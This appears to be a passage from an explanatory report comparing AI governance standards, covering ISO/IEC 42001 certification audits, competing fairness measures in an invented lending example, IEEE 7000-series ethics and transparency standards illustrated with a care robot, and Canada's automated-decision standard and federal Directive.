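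In stage 2 the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They might pick the latest version of the model and ask for its test results, the date of its risk assessment and the name of the manager who approved its release. They might also ask a data scientist how to report a concern, and see whether the answer matches the written procedure. The lender must fix any serious failure to meet a requirement before it can get the certificate. For a minor failure, it needs only an acceptable plan to fix it.

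ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules specific to AI. Together, the members of the audit team must know every control in Annex A. They must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. They must also know about bias and impact assessment, for which the standard cites TR 24027 and ISO/IEC 42005 as examples. The certifier may not outsource the work.

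An audit team's leader normally needs experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had that experience at first, so three information-security audits can count instead for up to two years after 2025. A lender certified today could therefore have been audited by a team whose leader has worked mainly in information security. Certificates issued before July 2025 predate all of these rules.

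If the lender passes the audit, it gets a certificate, typically valid for three years. Auditors return each year for a surveillance audit, which is narrower than the first, and the lender needs a recertification audit before the certificate expires. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, but a reader would need the statement itself to see which controls the lender left out. The lender has to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so it has considerable room to refuse.

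By now the auditors have seen who is responsible, how the lender tests the model, what it found and who accepted the remaining risk. But they have not had to decide whether a gap of 20 points is too large, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum for error rates or for differences between groups.

Auditors could still object to a limit that no model would ever exceed, because risk criteria have to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. The lender has also committed to meeting applicable requirements, and the audit team must know the law on AI. Ignoring a maximum gap set by law or a regulator would therefore also be a failure of the management system. If there is no such rule, the lender's own limit applies.

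### One model and three measures of bias

The choice of limit is only half of the problem, because the lender also chooses what to measure. TR 24027 describes several measures of bias, and they can disagree about the same model. Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
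| Applicants who would repay | 700 | 500 |
| Approved | 600 | 450 |
| Approved and would repay | 560 | 400 |

Demographic parity compares approval rates. The model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A (60%) and 450 of 1,000 in group B (45%). The difference is 15 percentage points, so the model disadvantages group B on this measure.

Equality of opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. The model approves 560 of the 700 such people in group A and 400 of the 500 in group B. Both rates are 80%, so the difference is zero and the model looks fair on this measure.

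A third approach is to compare the share of approved borrowers who would default, which is 40 out of 600 (6.7%) in group A and 50 out of 450 (11.1%) in group B. Someone who used this measure could say the model is too lenient towards group B.

There are reasonable arguments for each of these. People who favour equality of opportunity think a lender should treat applicants alike if they are equally likely to repay. Supporters of demographic parity may reply that group B's lower repayment rate could come from past discrimination, for example in pay, and that a lender who takes that rate as given helps to prolong it. The default rate matters most to someone who worries about pushing people into debts they cannot afford.

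The lender cannot satisfy everyone by building a slightly better model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) sets out six definitions of fairness and the impossibility result. Under this result, if two groups repay at different rates and the model makes some mistakes, it cannot both have equal default rates among approved borrowers and make each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups.

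Closing the gap in approval rates also has drawbacks. To reach a 60% approval rate in group B, the lender would have to approve 150 more people. At least 50 of them would default, because only 100 of the 550 people the model refused in that group would have repaid. The lender could instead refuse 150 more people in group A, or do some of each. TS 12791 describes techniques for reducing unwanted bias throughout a system's life, but someone first has to decide which bias is unwanted. Common techniques include rebalancing the training data and changing the cut-off score.

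A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it would have to estimate two of the figures in the table. Approval rates are much easier to count, and a lender might choose demographic parity for that reason alone.

The invented lender could obtain the same certificate in any of three cases. If it set a limit of 20 points on demographic parity, it could record its 15-point gap as acceptable and do nothing more. If it set the limit at 10 points, it would have to act on the gap or have a manager accept the risk in writing. If it measured equality of opportunity instead, it would find no gap.

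### Does the standard only certify paperwork?

The case for leaving out numerical limits is partly practical. No single limit suits every use of AI, and requirements about process still apply when the technology changes. For example, a lender that replaces a simple statistical scorecard with a neural network can keep its management system, although it has to reassess the risks.

Another argument for the standard is that it makes managers accountable. Before the lender adopted it, perhaps nobody there had decided how large a gap was acceptable. Now a named manager has approved the remaining risk in writing. If applicants sue or a regulator investigates, the record could show what the managers knew and when. Managers are probably more careful about what they sign if they expect someone to read it later.

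The objection is that certification covers only paperwork. A lender with a gap of 2 points and one with a gap of 19 can hold identical certificates, so the certificate doesn't help an applicant choose between them. Dhiman describes the limitation more neutrally, saying that the standard leaves the definition of an unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

The standard may even reward setting a loose limit. A lender that sets its limit at 5 points and then records a gap of 8 has to explain the result and draw up a plan, while a lender with the same gap and a limit of 20 does not. Auditors can challenge an absurd limit, but 20 points is not obviously absurd, and the standard gives no number to compare it with.

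The work behind the certificate may still be useful, even though the objection is right about what the certificate proves. A lender that had never compared approval rates between groups might well discover a gap during its first impact assessment, and some managers would want to fix it. Only evidence from companies can show how often that happens.

The variety of AI systems is a good reason not to set one limit for all of them, but a weaker reason not to set limits for particular uses. In 1978 US government agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Under the same rule, group B in the invented loan example would fall short, because 45% is only three-quarters of 60%. The rule has many critics, but it shows that a numerical threshold is possible.

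The variety of systems also does not explain why a certified lender may keep its chosen measure and limit secret. A requirement to publish both would suit any system, including future technology, and would let applicants and journalists compare lenders. Companies would probably object that publishing a limit invites lawsuits, and some might choose a vaguer measure in response. Still, the requirement would answer much of the paperwork objection without requiring SC 42 to pick a single number.

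So far there is little sign of the text becoming stricter. The European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) keeps the original text unchanged. CEN, one of the European standards organisations, approved this edition on 13 March 2026, but approval alone does not give certified companies a presumption of conformity with EU law. The title of the draft ISO/IEC 42007, as listed by OIML, mentions only a high-level framework and guidance, so any actual limits would probably have to come from the assessment schemes that people design using the standard.

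### Generative AI and agents

ISO/IEC 42001 already applies to generative AI and to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The technical documents fit these systems less well. TS 12791 covers only systems that sort cases into categories (classification) or predict a number (regression). If the lender adds a chatbot that discusses loans with customers, the chatbot has no approval rate to compare. It might encourage some customers to apply and subtly discourage others, and the lender would need a different kind of test to detect this.

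SC 42's 2025 plan lists new projects on risks in generative AI, applications of generative AI, reporting AI incidents, and implementing ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *ART/1*, the work list of the British committee that follows SC 42, gives 8 June 2026 as the start of drafting for TS 25568, which is titled as guidance and covers risks in generative AI.

Work on AI agents is at an earlier stage and appears in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's plan only in the working groups' road maps. The group on data listed data management for agents as a topic for the following 12 months. The group on use cases gave itself 36 months, until 2028, to identify possible projects on agents. If a project began then and took as long as ISO/IEC 42001 did, the standard would be published in about 2032, though a Technical Specification could be quicker. The testing group put its document on systems that keep learning after release more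 than five years away.

Until then, organisations have to work out for themselves how the general clauses apply to agents. Suppose the lender lets an agent request documents from applicants, check them and make small loans without human approval. The risk assessment should cover what the agent can do as well as how accurately it scores people. The lender would also have to decide how much the agent can lend before a person steps in. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no figure for this, just as it gives none for the gap in approval rates.

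The audit cycle is also slow for this kind of system. If the agent runs on another company's language model, the supplier may replace that model several times between surveillance visits. Clause 6 requires the lender to plan changes to its management system, and a well-run lender would retest the agent after each replacement, but the auditors would see the test records up to a year later. Dhiman concludes that general-purpose and agentic systems are outpacing ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the main American risk framework.

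## What the IEEE's ethics documents and 7000-series standards require

The IEEE's ethics standards mostly apply to a single product or service, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation. Several of the IEEE standards cover how engineers should design the product or service, but IEEE 7001, on transparency, also has requirements that an inspector can check on the finished system.

### From principles to numbered standards

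The full name of the IEEE's 2016 ethics initiative is the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. In a background note, the IEEE said the initiative aimed to move beyond both paranoia and uncritical admiration of AI software and robots. Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development* argues that people should define their ethical concerns before they create a technology, because that is the best way to avoid unintended harm.

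The initiative's main publication went through two drafts. More than a hundred people contributed to the first, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), which invited public comments. A second draft followed in December 2017, with more than 250 contributors and over a hundred recommendations, according to Explore AI Ethics' *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017). The finished version, which the IEEE calls the First Edition, came out in 2019 and has eight general principles:

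- Human rights. Systems should respect, promote and protect internationally recognised rights.
- Well-being. Developers should treat an increase in human well-being as a primary measure of success.
- Data agency. People should be able to get at their data, share it securely and keep control of their identity.
- Effectiveness. Developers and operators should provide evidence that a system is fit for its purpose.
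- Transparency. It should always be possible to discover the basis of a particular decision.
- Accountability. A system should provide a clear rationale for its decisions.
- Awareness of misuse. Developers should guard against misuse and other risks.
- Competence. Developers should specify the skills that operators need, and operators should have them.

An auditor could not check most of these principles as written. The transparency principle, for example, does not specify who should be able to discover the basis of a decision, how soon, or in how much detail. A standard has to settle such points. The IEEE started on the standards before it had finished the principles, approving the IEEE 7000 project three months before the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*. *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth, 2018) reported that eleven projects were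 under way by May 2018.

The table shows what happened to the first fifteen numbers. It combines the IEEE's list of its AI standards with newer entries from *PARs Under Development*, an IEEE committee's web page. A PAR is the IEEE's authorisation for a project, and a "P" before a number marks a project that is not yet a standard.

| Number | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | Standard, 2021 |
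| 7001 | Transparency | Standard, 2021 |
| 7002 | Data privacy process | Standard, 2022 |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | Standard, 2024 |
| P7004 | Data about children and students | Still a project; current authorisation dates from June 2020 |
| 7005 | Employers' use of staff data | Standard, 2021 |
| P7006 | AI agents that manage personal data | Authorisation had an end date of December 2021; no longer on the IEEE's list |
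| 7007 | Formal definitions for ethical robotics | Standard, 2021 |
| P7008 | Nudging by robots and AI | Still a project; authorised June 2017 |
| 7009 | Fail-safe design | Standard, 2024 |
| 7010 | Effects on well-being | Recommended practice, 2020 |
| P7011 | Rating the trustworthiness of news sources | Still a project, with an acting chair |
| 7012 | Privacy terms that machines can read | Standard, 2025 |
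| P7013 | Facial analysis | IEEE withdrew the project by January 2020 |
| 7014 | Systems that imitate empathy | Standard, 2024 |

Ten of the fifteen have now been published, but some took a long time. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) dates the bias and fail-safe projects to 2017, so each took about seven years. The privacy-terms project was authorised in December 2017, according to Customer Commons' *P7012*, and took about eight. The nudging project is more than nine years old. According to IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, the standard would require organisations to produce evidence that they had taken steps to prevent harm from systems that subtly influence people. There is still no IEEE standard for such influence, although many people now talk to chatbots that could exert it.

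The initiative continues as the Global Initiative 2.0, a relaunch its executive committee agreed to in 2023. According to the IEEE, the initiative plans to explore a further family of standards for generative AI and large language models, write toolkits for particular industries, build a community of "AI Safety Champions" and run an awareness campaign for the 7000 series. The campaign suggests the IEEE thinks too few people know about its existing standards. The IEEE also continues to start new projects, including P7022, on trustworthy generative and agentic AI in businesses. In 2026 it published 7014.1, on imitated empathy in general-purpose AI that acts as a partner to its user.

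### How IEEE 7000 turns values into design features

IEEE 7000 describes a process for a project team. ISO also publishes the text as *Systems and software engineering* (2022), which gives a care robot for a nursing home as an example of a suitable product. In the example below, a manufacturer is designing such a robot to fetch things for residents, remind them to take their medicine and call a nurse after a fall. The details are invented, but the five processes come from the standard.

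1. Describe how people will use the robot and where. The standard calls this the concept of operations. The team identifies the residents and nurses who will use the robot, and others whom it will affect, such as visitors. It also works out what data the robot collects and where the data goes.
2. Draw out people's values and rank them. The team talks to residents, relatives and nurses, using ethical theories as prompts. One theory directs attention to good and bad consequences, another to people's character, and a third to duties. Residents object to a camera in the bedroom, nurses want to know about falls at once, and relatives worry that the home will send the robot in place of a human visitor. The team sorts these concerns into privacy, safety and companionship, and decides which matter most.
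3. Turn the values into ethical value requirements. For privacy, the team writes that residents must be able to stop the robot from filming in their bedroom, and to see at a glance whether it is filming.
4. Design the robot around the risks to those requirements. A software switch could fail, or someone could override it remotely, so the engineers choose a physical shutter over the lens and a light that shows when the camera is on.
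5. Keep a record and share it. This process runs alongside the other four. The record links the shutter to the requirement, the requirement to privacy, and privacy to what the residents told the team.

The record is also useful after launch. If an engineer proposes removing the shutter to save money, colleagues can look up why it is there. An auditor can follow the chain in either direction, and might find a value that the team ranked highly but that led to no feature.

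According to the standard, the process gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy, and it does not cover health, security and safety in detail because other standards do. It also works best when the team knows where people will use the product. The standard's examples of less suitable products are a generic camera system and a computer chip, while an AI chat system is suitable if it has a specific use, such as medical advice or language teaching. A company that releases a general-purpose language model would therefore struggle with the first step, since it cannot list everyone the model's uses will affect. A company that builds a medical chatbot on that model could follow the process, but the model's developer would already have made many of the design choices.

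National bodies voted on IEEE 7000 only after the IEEE had published it. ISO held a fast-track ballot on the text between May and October 2022, and in November it became ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. It went through SC 7, the JTC 1 subcommittee on software and systems engineering, rather than SC 42. This fits its contents, because IEEE 7000 covers any kind of system and treats AI as one case. People who look only at SC 42's catalogue will therefore miss the one international standard that sets out, step by step, how to design for ethical values.

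### How IEEE 7001 measures transparency

IEEE 7001 covers systems ranging from robot toys to loan-recommendation software. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft as it stood shortly before it became a standard. The draft defines transparency as giving a stakeholder information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision or action, and meaningful to them.

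Different people need different information, so the draft has separate requirements for five groups:

- users;
- the general public and bystanders;
- agencies that certify safety;
- people who investigate incidents and accidents;
- lawyers and expert witnesses.

Each group has a scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. Level 1 requires what a well-designed system of 2021 would usually have or could easily add. The drafters deliberately set the higher levels above normal practice, and some of those levels depended on unfinished research. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the published standard kept five levels for each group.

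Winfield and colleagues give a short version of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual guide in place of a plain manual | A log, with dates and times, of sensor readings, users' commands and the signals that move the robot |
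| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in an existing open or industry format, which also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. Because the levels for users are not cumulative, a manufacturer can provide the answers required at level 3 without the simulation required at level 2.

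### Scoring a care robot

Suppose a resident calls the care robot and reaches for its arm for support. The robot rolls backwards and the resident falls. At level 1, an investigator can watch a recording of the accident, but the recording does not show why the robot moved. A motor may have failed, or a nurse may have sent a command from another room.

The log at level 2 rules out both explanations. It contains no command from a nurse, and it shows that the robot's own software reversed the motors when a sensor detected something 30 centimetres away. Level 3 adds the decision to move away from an obstacle. Level 4 adds the reason: the software had classed the resident's arm as an obstacle, and its collision-avoidance rule took priority over the call. The manufacturer now knows which rule to change. At level 5 the investigator also gets tools for replaying the sequence, which would help with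 a long or complicated log.

The resident's needs are different. The manual at level 1 may explain that the robot keeps its distance from obstacles, but a frail person may never read it. The simulation at level 2 would be easier to follow. At level 3 the resident could ask why the robot moved and hear that something came too close, but this explanation would come too late to prevent the accident. At level 4 the resident could have asked beforehand, "What would you do if I leaned on you?" and learned that the robot would back away.

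If the robot had a manual and a "why" function, but no simulation or "what if" function, it would meet levels 1 and 3 for users. If it also made a recording and kept a full log that included its decisions, in the manufacturer's own format, it would meet only level 2 for investigators, because level 3 for investigators requires an existing open or industry format. In 2021 no such format existed for robots in general. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) reported an open draft specification for an "ethical black box" in social robots, which could help fill the gap.

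An assessor can test these requirements on the robot by pressing the button to see whether an explanation appears, or by opening the log to look for the reasons. The standard also sets the pass mark, whereas the lender in the earlier example could choose its own. These are the clearest examples in the three bodies' AI standards of transparency requirements that apply to how a system works and not just to how a company documents it.

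The test still mainly checks whether a feature exists. When Winfield and colleagues wrote, robots that could answer "why" and "what if" questions were beyond the state of the art. A manufacturer can now connect a language model that will answer both fluently, so it is easier to provide the function than to be sure that its answers are true. The definition of transparency does require honesty, and a careful assessor could stage several incidents and compare the robot's explanations with its log, but that takes much longer than confirming that the function exists. Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people too confident in a model, so a resident might trust the robot too much even if every answer is accurate.

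The compliance rule is also weak. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one of the five groups, so a robot could qualify with a decent manual alone. Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and say a system should be described by its score for each group, with the supporting evidence.

Their two worked examples show how to do this. An imaginary robot teddy bear meets levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public, and level 2 for each of the other groups. An imaginary company planning a vacuum cleaner for hospitals chooses level 3 rather than level 4 for investigators, because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. The company has to write down its reasons, which a hospital could disagree with before buying.

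IEEE 7001 leaves the right level of transparency for a care robot to an assessment of the ethical risks, which the manufacturer would normally carry out or commission. But the levels mean the same thing for every manufacturer, so a nursing home that obtained two robots' scores could compare them.

One criticism is that people's needs vary too much for a common scale. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of generative AI, tested this with short scenarios. The share of end-users who prioritised information on usage limits rose from 12% in a low-stakes scenario to 44% in one about health. The study concludes that no single transparency standard can serve every situation. IEEE 7001 partly avoids the problem by separating the five groups and letting the choice of level depend on risk. But the study found that needs changed within a single group, end-users, and the users' scale in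 the short version does not specifically mention a system's limits. Winfield and colleagues hoped that later standards would adapt the general definitions to particular fields, such as healthcare.

Researchers have applied the standard outside a worked example. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes a service robot experiment that followed the provisions for non-expert users, the public and bystanders. The robot gave people more information, with supporting gestures, and the researchers put up signs in the room.

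### Bias, well-being and CertifAIEd

IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, is a process standard like IEEE 7000. The project's stated purpose was to help users certify how they had worked to address bias, including bias against groups that the law does not explicitly protect. The draft that Koene and colleagues described required developers to record and justify the criteria behind a system's decisions. The lender would have to explain why it compares approval rates among people who would repay rather than among all applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 does not specifically require that explanation. However, the lender could reasonably justify any of the three measures in the earlier example, and having to justify a measure does not limit the size of the gap. A separate project, P3198, covers methods for evaluating fairness in machine learning.

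IEEE 7010 covers how a system affects people's lives. It is a recommended practice, the IEEE's term for a document that mostly uses "should". An organisation first analyses internally whom its system might affect and how. It then talks to users and other stakeholders, for example in interviews and focus groups, and uses what it learns to choose indicators of well-being. *IEEE 7010* (2020), an introduction to the document, stresses that this process goes well beyond ordinary product testing because the organisation has to consider effects over the system's whole life.

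The maker of the care robot might expect it to reduce loneliness. After talking to relatives, the company might decide to track how lonely residents feel and how many human visitors they have, before and after the robot arrives. If loneliness rises because staff visit less often, the company should reconsider the design or advise the home to use the robot differently. This document comes closest in the series to measuring outcomes for people. But the organisation chooses the indicators, and a company that expects visits to fall could choose not to track them.

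CertifAIEd is the IEEE's certification scheme for the ethics of AI systems. It grew out of a programme that began in 2018, and its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An IEEE-trained assessor first helps draw up a profile of the system, including whom it affects and how serious the harm could be. The profile determines which criteria apply. The organisation then supplies evidence that it meets them, and an independent certifier reviews the assessment and decides whether to award the mark.

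The CertifAIEd mark applies to a product or service, so it is more informative about a particular system than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the lender obtained the mark for its scoring software, the assessor would have examined evidence about that software, though much of the evidence can be documents on policies and procedures. The mark's criteria are separate from the 7000 series, so a CertifAIEd mark for transparency does not show the system's level under IEEE 7001.

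### Which values should win?

The camera on the care robot creates a conflict that neither IEEE 7000 nor IEEE 7001 resolves. Residents want a shutter, but nurses want the robot to notice falls, and even IEEE 7001's level 1 for accident investigators requires a recording of the robot's surroundings. If a resident falls in the bedroom with the shutter closed, there may be no recording and no call for help. A manufacturer could follow IEEE 7000 correctly whether it put privacy first and fitted the shutter or put safety first and left it out.

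A sceptic would conclude that the process lets companies choose the values that suit them. The manufacturer decides which stakeholders to consult and has an interest in the result, since a shutter costs money and video of residents may help train its software. It could consult the residents, rank privacy third and document the decision thoroughly.

IEEE 7000 itself acknowledges much of this. It does not prescribe what is ethical and leaves the choice of values to project teams, stakeholders and the organisation's leaders. It also warns that the process cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the "moral capabilities and choices" of the people who use it. The drafters respond that values depend on the culture in which people will use a system, and that the standard helps organisations make their choices visible to users, auditors and governments and take responsibility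 for them.

The first half of that answer is partly convincing. Always ranking privacy above safety would be wrong for some residents, such as a person with dementia who falls every week, and the opposite ranking would be wrong for others. But a standard can set minimum conditions without ranking every value. For example, it could require the consent of residents or their representatives before a robot films in a bedroom. The human-rights principle in *Ethically Aligned Design* seems to support this approach.

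How useful the record is depends on who sees it. A nursing home that reads it before buying can reject a robot whose maker ranked privacy third. A resident who moves in later has much less choice and may not know the record exists. The process probably does the most good when a team has overlooked the privacy risk of a camera in the bedroom, and the least when managers know about the risk but want the footage.

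The withdrawn project on facial analysis, P7013, would have gone further by including rules for reporting accuracy and a rating system to determine where people should not use the technology at all, according to StandICT.eu's *Inclusion and Application Standards for Automated Facial Analysis Technology*. Its chair was Joy Buolamwini, a researcher known for showing that commercial facial-analysis software made more errors on darker-skinned women. She had stepped down by October 2018 (IEEE, 2018). In December 2019 the responsible committee discussed the project's authorisation, leadership and chances of progress, then voted without objection to dissolve the working group (IEEE, 2019). Notes from January 2020 confirm the withdrawal and mention plans for a new group with better links to developers of facial recognition (IEEE, 2020).

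The minutes do not mention a dispute over where to ban the technology, so the project may have failed for ordinary reasons, such as the lack of a chair. The IEEE did publish a face-recognition standard, IEEE 2945, in 2023, but its summary lists only requirements for function, performance and security.

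## What Canada's standard for automated decision systems requires

The first edition of Canada's AI standard, CAN/CIOSC 101:2019, sets minimum requirements for bringing ethics into the design and use of automated decision systems, according to the OECD's *Ethical design and use of automated decision systems*. It applies to every kind of organisation, including companies, government bodies and charities, but covers only systems that use machine learning. For example, a program that learned from old hiring records to reject applicants without a driving licence is covered, but a program that applies the same rule written by a manager is not.

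Keith Jansa, who then ran the CIO Strategy Council, said the council needed to be very specific about what the standard covered, according to IT World Canada's *Canada's CIO Strategy Council publishes national AI standards*. He also called it a benchmark for the management process that organisations should have in place. This focus on process makes the standard closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to IEEE 7001, which sets transparency levels that an inspector can test on the product.

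The council claimed that its framework "can be both measured and tested for conformity", Global Government Forum reported. However, the AI Standards Hub's *Ethical design and use of automated decision systems* (2021) describes the requirements as principles-based, with practices that may depend on an organisation's size, ownership, operations, strategy and risks. That flexibility makes sense for a standard that has to suit both banks and small charities, but an auditor has to judge whether a small organisation's lighter process is good enough, and two auditors could easily disagree.

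Accountants can do some of this checking. CPA Ontario's *Mastering Digital Assurance in the Age of AI* says they can use the international standard ISO/IEC 17029 to verify that an organisation complies with standards like this one.

### A company screens job applicants

The standard has five parts, each with detailed questions for the people who design and operate a system, according to IT World Canada's *Can standards help a CIO address AI/ML risks?*. Suppose a delivery company with 200 employees receives 2,000 job applications a year. It trains a model on its past hiring decisions, and its recruiters interview only the 400 applicants with the highest scores. The five headings below come from the standard, but the company's actions and the auditor's checks are invented.

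1. Risk management. The company writes down what could go wrong and makes the head of personnel responsible. The main risk is that the model will copy the preferences of past recruiters, since it learned from their decisions. An auditor could check that the company did this before it started using the model.
2. Ethics by design. In a trial, the model shortlists 22% of men and 17% of women. The developers find that it rewards experience of night shifts, which fewer women have, although the company only delivers during the day. They remove that factor, and the rates change to 21% and 18.5%. An auditor could ask them to repeat the test on the same data.
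3. Deployment. The job advertisement explains that software scores applications, and recruiters can overrule a score. MobileSyrup's *CIO Strategy Council releases standards for artificial intelligence use* lists safeguards for human intervention among the standard's principles. An auditor could look up how often recruiters have overruled the model. If they never have, the safeguard may exist only on paper.
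4. Monitoring and maintenance. Every three months the company compares shortlisting rates again. It also interviews 20 randomly chosen people with low scores, because otherwise it would never find out whether the model was rejecting good drivers. An auditor could ask what the company did the last time a figure got worse.
5. Appeals and escalation. The rejection email explains how to ask for a review by a person.

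One rejected applicant drove vans for eight years and then spent three years caring for a parent. The applicant appeals, and a recruiter who has not seen the score reads the application and finds nothing wrong with it. The recruiter then checks the score and sees that the model deducted points for the three years without a job. The company offers the applicant an interview.

The recruiter also escalates the problem to the head of personnel, whose team finds 31 other applicants with similar gaps and reviews their applications too. Otherwise, the appeal would help only one person. Most rejected applicants never appeal, because they don't know why the company turned them down and many will already be applying elsewhere.

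An auditor could read a sample of appeals and check who decided them, how long they took and whether the reviewer had the power to change the result. The number of appeals is less informative, because a company with two appeals a year may have an accurate model or may have made the instructions for appealing hard to find.

Appeals are more prominent in the Canadian standard than in ISO/IEC 42001, where none of the seven clauses of requirements is devoted to them. But neither the official scope nor IT World Canada's outline mentions a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups. The delivery company, like the lender in the earlier example, is therefore probably free to decide that 21% and 18.5% are close enough.

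### What changed in the second edition

The current text, CAN/DGSI 101:2025, is the second edition of the same standard. The public could comment on a draft from 18 July to 16 September 2024, as the Privacy and Access Council of Canada announced in *Have Your Say on the Ethical Use of AI* (2024). The Standards Council of Canada's *Ethical Design and Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small and Medium Organizations* (2024) lists the edition's publication date as 31 December 2024.

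The first edition may also have been amended or reissued before the 2024 draft. The AI Standards Hub dates the older text to 1 October 2021, two years after the council first published it. That date probably doesn't mark a full new edition, since the 2024 draft was the second.

The most visible change is that the second edition is for small and medium organisations, typically those with fewer than 500 employees, while the first was for organisations of any size. According to a note, larger organisations may also benefit. In 2019, Alex Benay hoped that banks and governments would insist on the standard when they bought technology. They still could, but the requirements are now aimed at their smaller suppliers rather than at the banks themselves.

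The new scope explicitly includes generative AI but still limits the standard to machine learning "for automated decisions". The standard clearly applies if the delivery company uses a language model to rank applications, but it is hard to identify an automated decision when a recruiter uses the same model to polish a job advertisement.

The scope also now mentions tools that an organisation buys and deploys internally. This matters for small employers, few of which could train a screening model themselves. But several of the five parts are harder to carry out with a bought tool. The delivery company could still compare shortlisting rates and hear appeals, but it might not be able to find out that the model rewards night shifts, or remove that factor, without the supplier's help. A company with 200 employees has little bargaining power to get that help.

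The second edition aims to help organisations align with the OECD's AI principles, a risk management framework from NIST (the US standards agency), and the Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Alignment is weaker than compliance, so a federal department that followed the standard perfectly would still have to meet every requirement in the Directive.

A third edition may be on the way. The Digital Governance Standards Institute gives the standard the stage code 90.92, which in ISO's system means that a committee is going to revise it, though the institute's codes may differ. The same technical committee is also writing a standard on AI that helps doctors make clinical decisions. According to IT World Canada, Jansa expected in 2019 that the general standard would develop as organisations in fields such as healthcare put it into practice.

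### The federal Directive is a different document

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is separate from the standard, though their names and subjects are similar. It is a set of orders from the federal government to its own institutions. It took effect on 1 April 2019, about six months before the standard came out, and institutions had a year to comply, according to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*. The details below come from the April 2023 version, and some may have changed in a newer version dated June 2025.

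The Directive binds fewer organisations than the standard addresses, but it covers more kinds of technology. It applies to any tool that makes or assists an administrative decision about a client, even if the tool follows simple rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Directive would therefore cover the driving-licence rule if a department used it to decide who gets a permit. The Directive does not apply to systems still in testing, or to bodies that report directly to Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

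Before launching a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is an online questionnaire, and publish the results. One version had 51 questions about risk and 34 about measures to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The sections listed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) include the reasons for automation, the algorithm, the data, the kind of decision and whom the department has consulted. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), which compared several such questionnaires, noted that the Canadian one is unusual in scoring answers as the user enters them.

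The score puts the system at one of four levels. Level I is for decisions with little or no impact, whose effects are usually brief and reversible. Level IV is for decisions with very high impact, whose effects are often irreversible. The duties grow with the level:

| | Level I | Level IV |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | At least two experts, or a description of the system in a peer-reviewed journal |
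| Notice to the public | None | A notice wherever people use the service, plus published documentation |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | A human must decide |
| Explanation | A general one, published for common results | An individual one for anyone refused a benefit or service |
| Staff training | None | Recurring courses, with proof that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration |

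Outside review starts at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. From Level III up, a human must make the final decision. At Level III, the department's top official must also approve the system.

In outline, the risk questions produce a raw score, as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. A resulting score of up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

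This deduction can move a system to a lower level. Suppose a system has a raw score of 56%, which puts it at Level III. Strong answers on reducing risk lower its score to about 48%, which is Level II, where the software may decide without a human. There is a case for this, since a well-managed system needs fewer extra safeguards, and the deduction gives departments a reason to adopt good practices early. But the points depend on the department's own answers, and a good score can exempt it from one of the Directive's strictest rules. Publishing the answers helps because outsiders can challenge implausible ones.

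### How an auditor could check the Directive

Some of the Directive's requirements are easy to check. For example, a department must publish its assessment before it launches the system, and an auditor can verify this by comparing the two dates.

The requirement "The final decision must be made by a human" is also clear, but compliance is harder to judge. An auditor could confirm that an official approved each decision, but if the records show that one official approved 300 refusals in ten minutes, the software effectively made those decisions. The auditor would learn more from how long officials spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

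The requirement on bias is weaker. Departments must develop processes for testing the data and the model for "unintended biases" before launch. An auditor could ask for the process and the test results, but the Directive, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets no limit on how large a bias may be.

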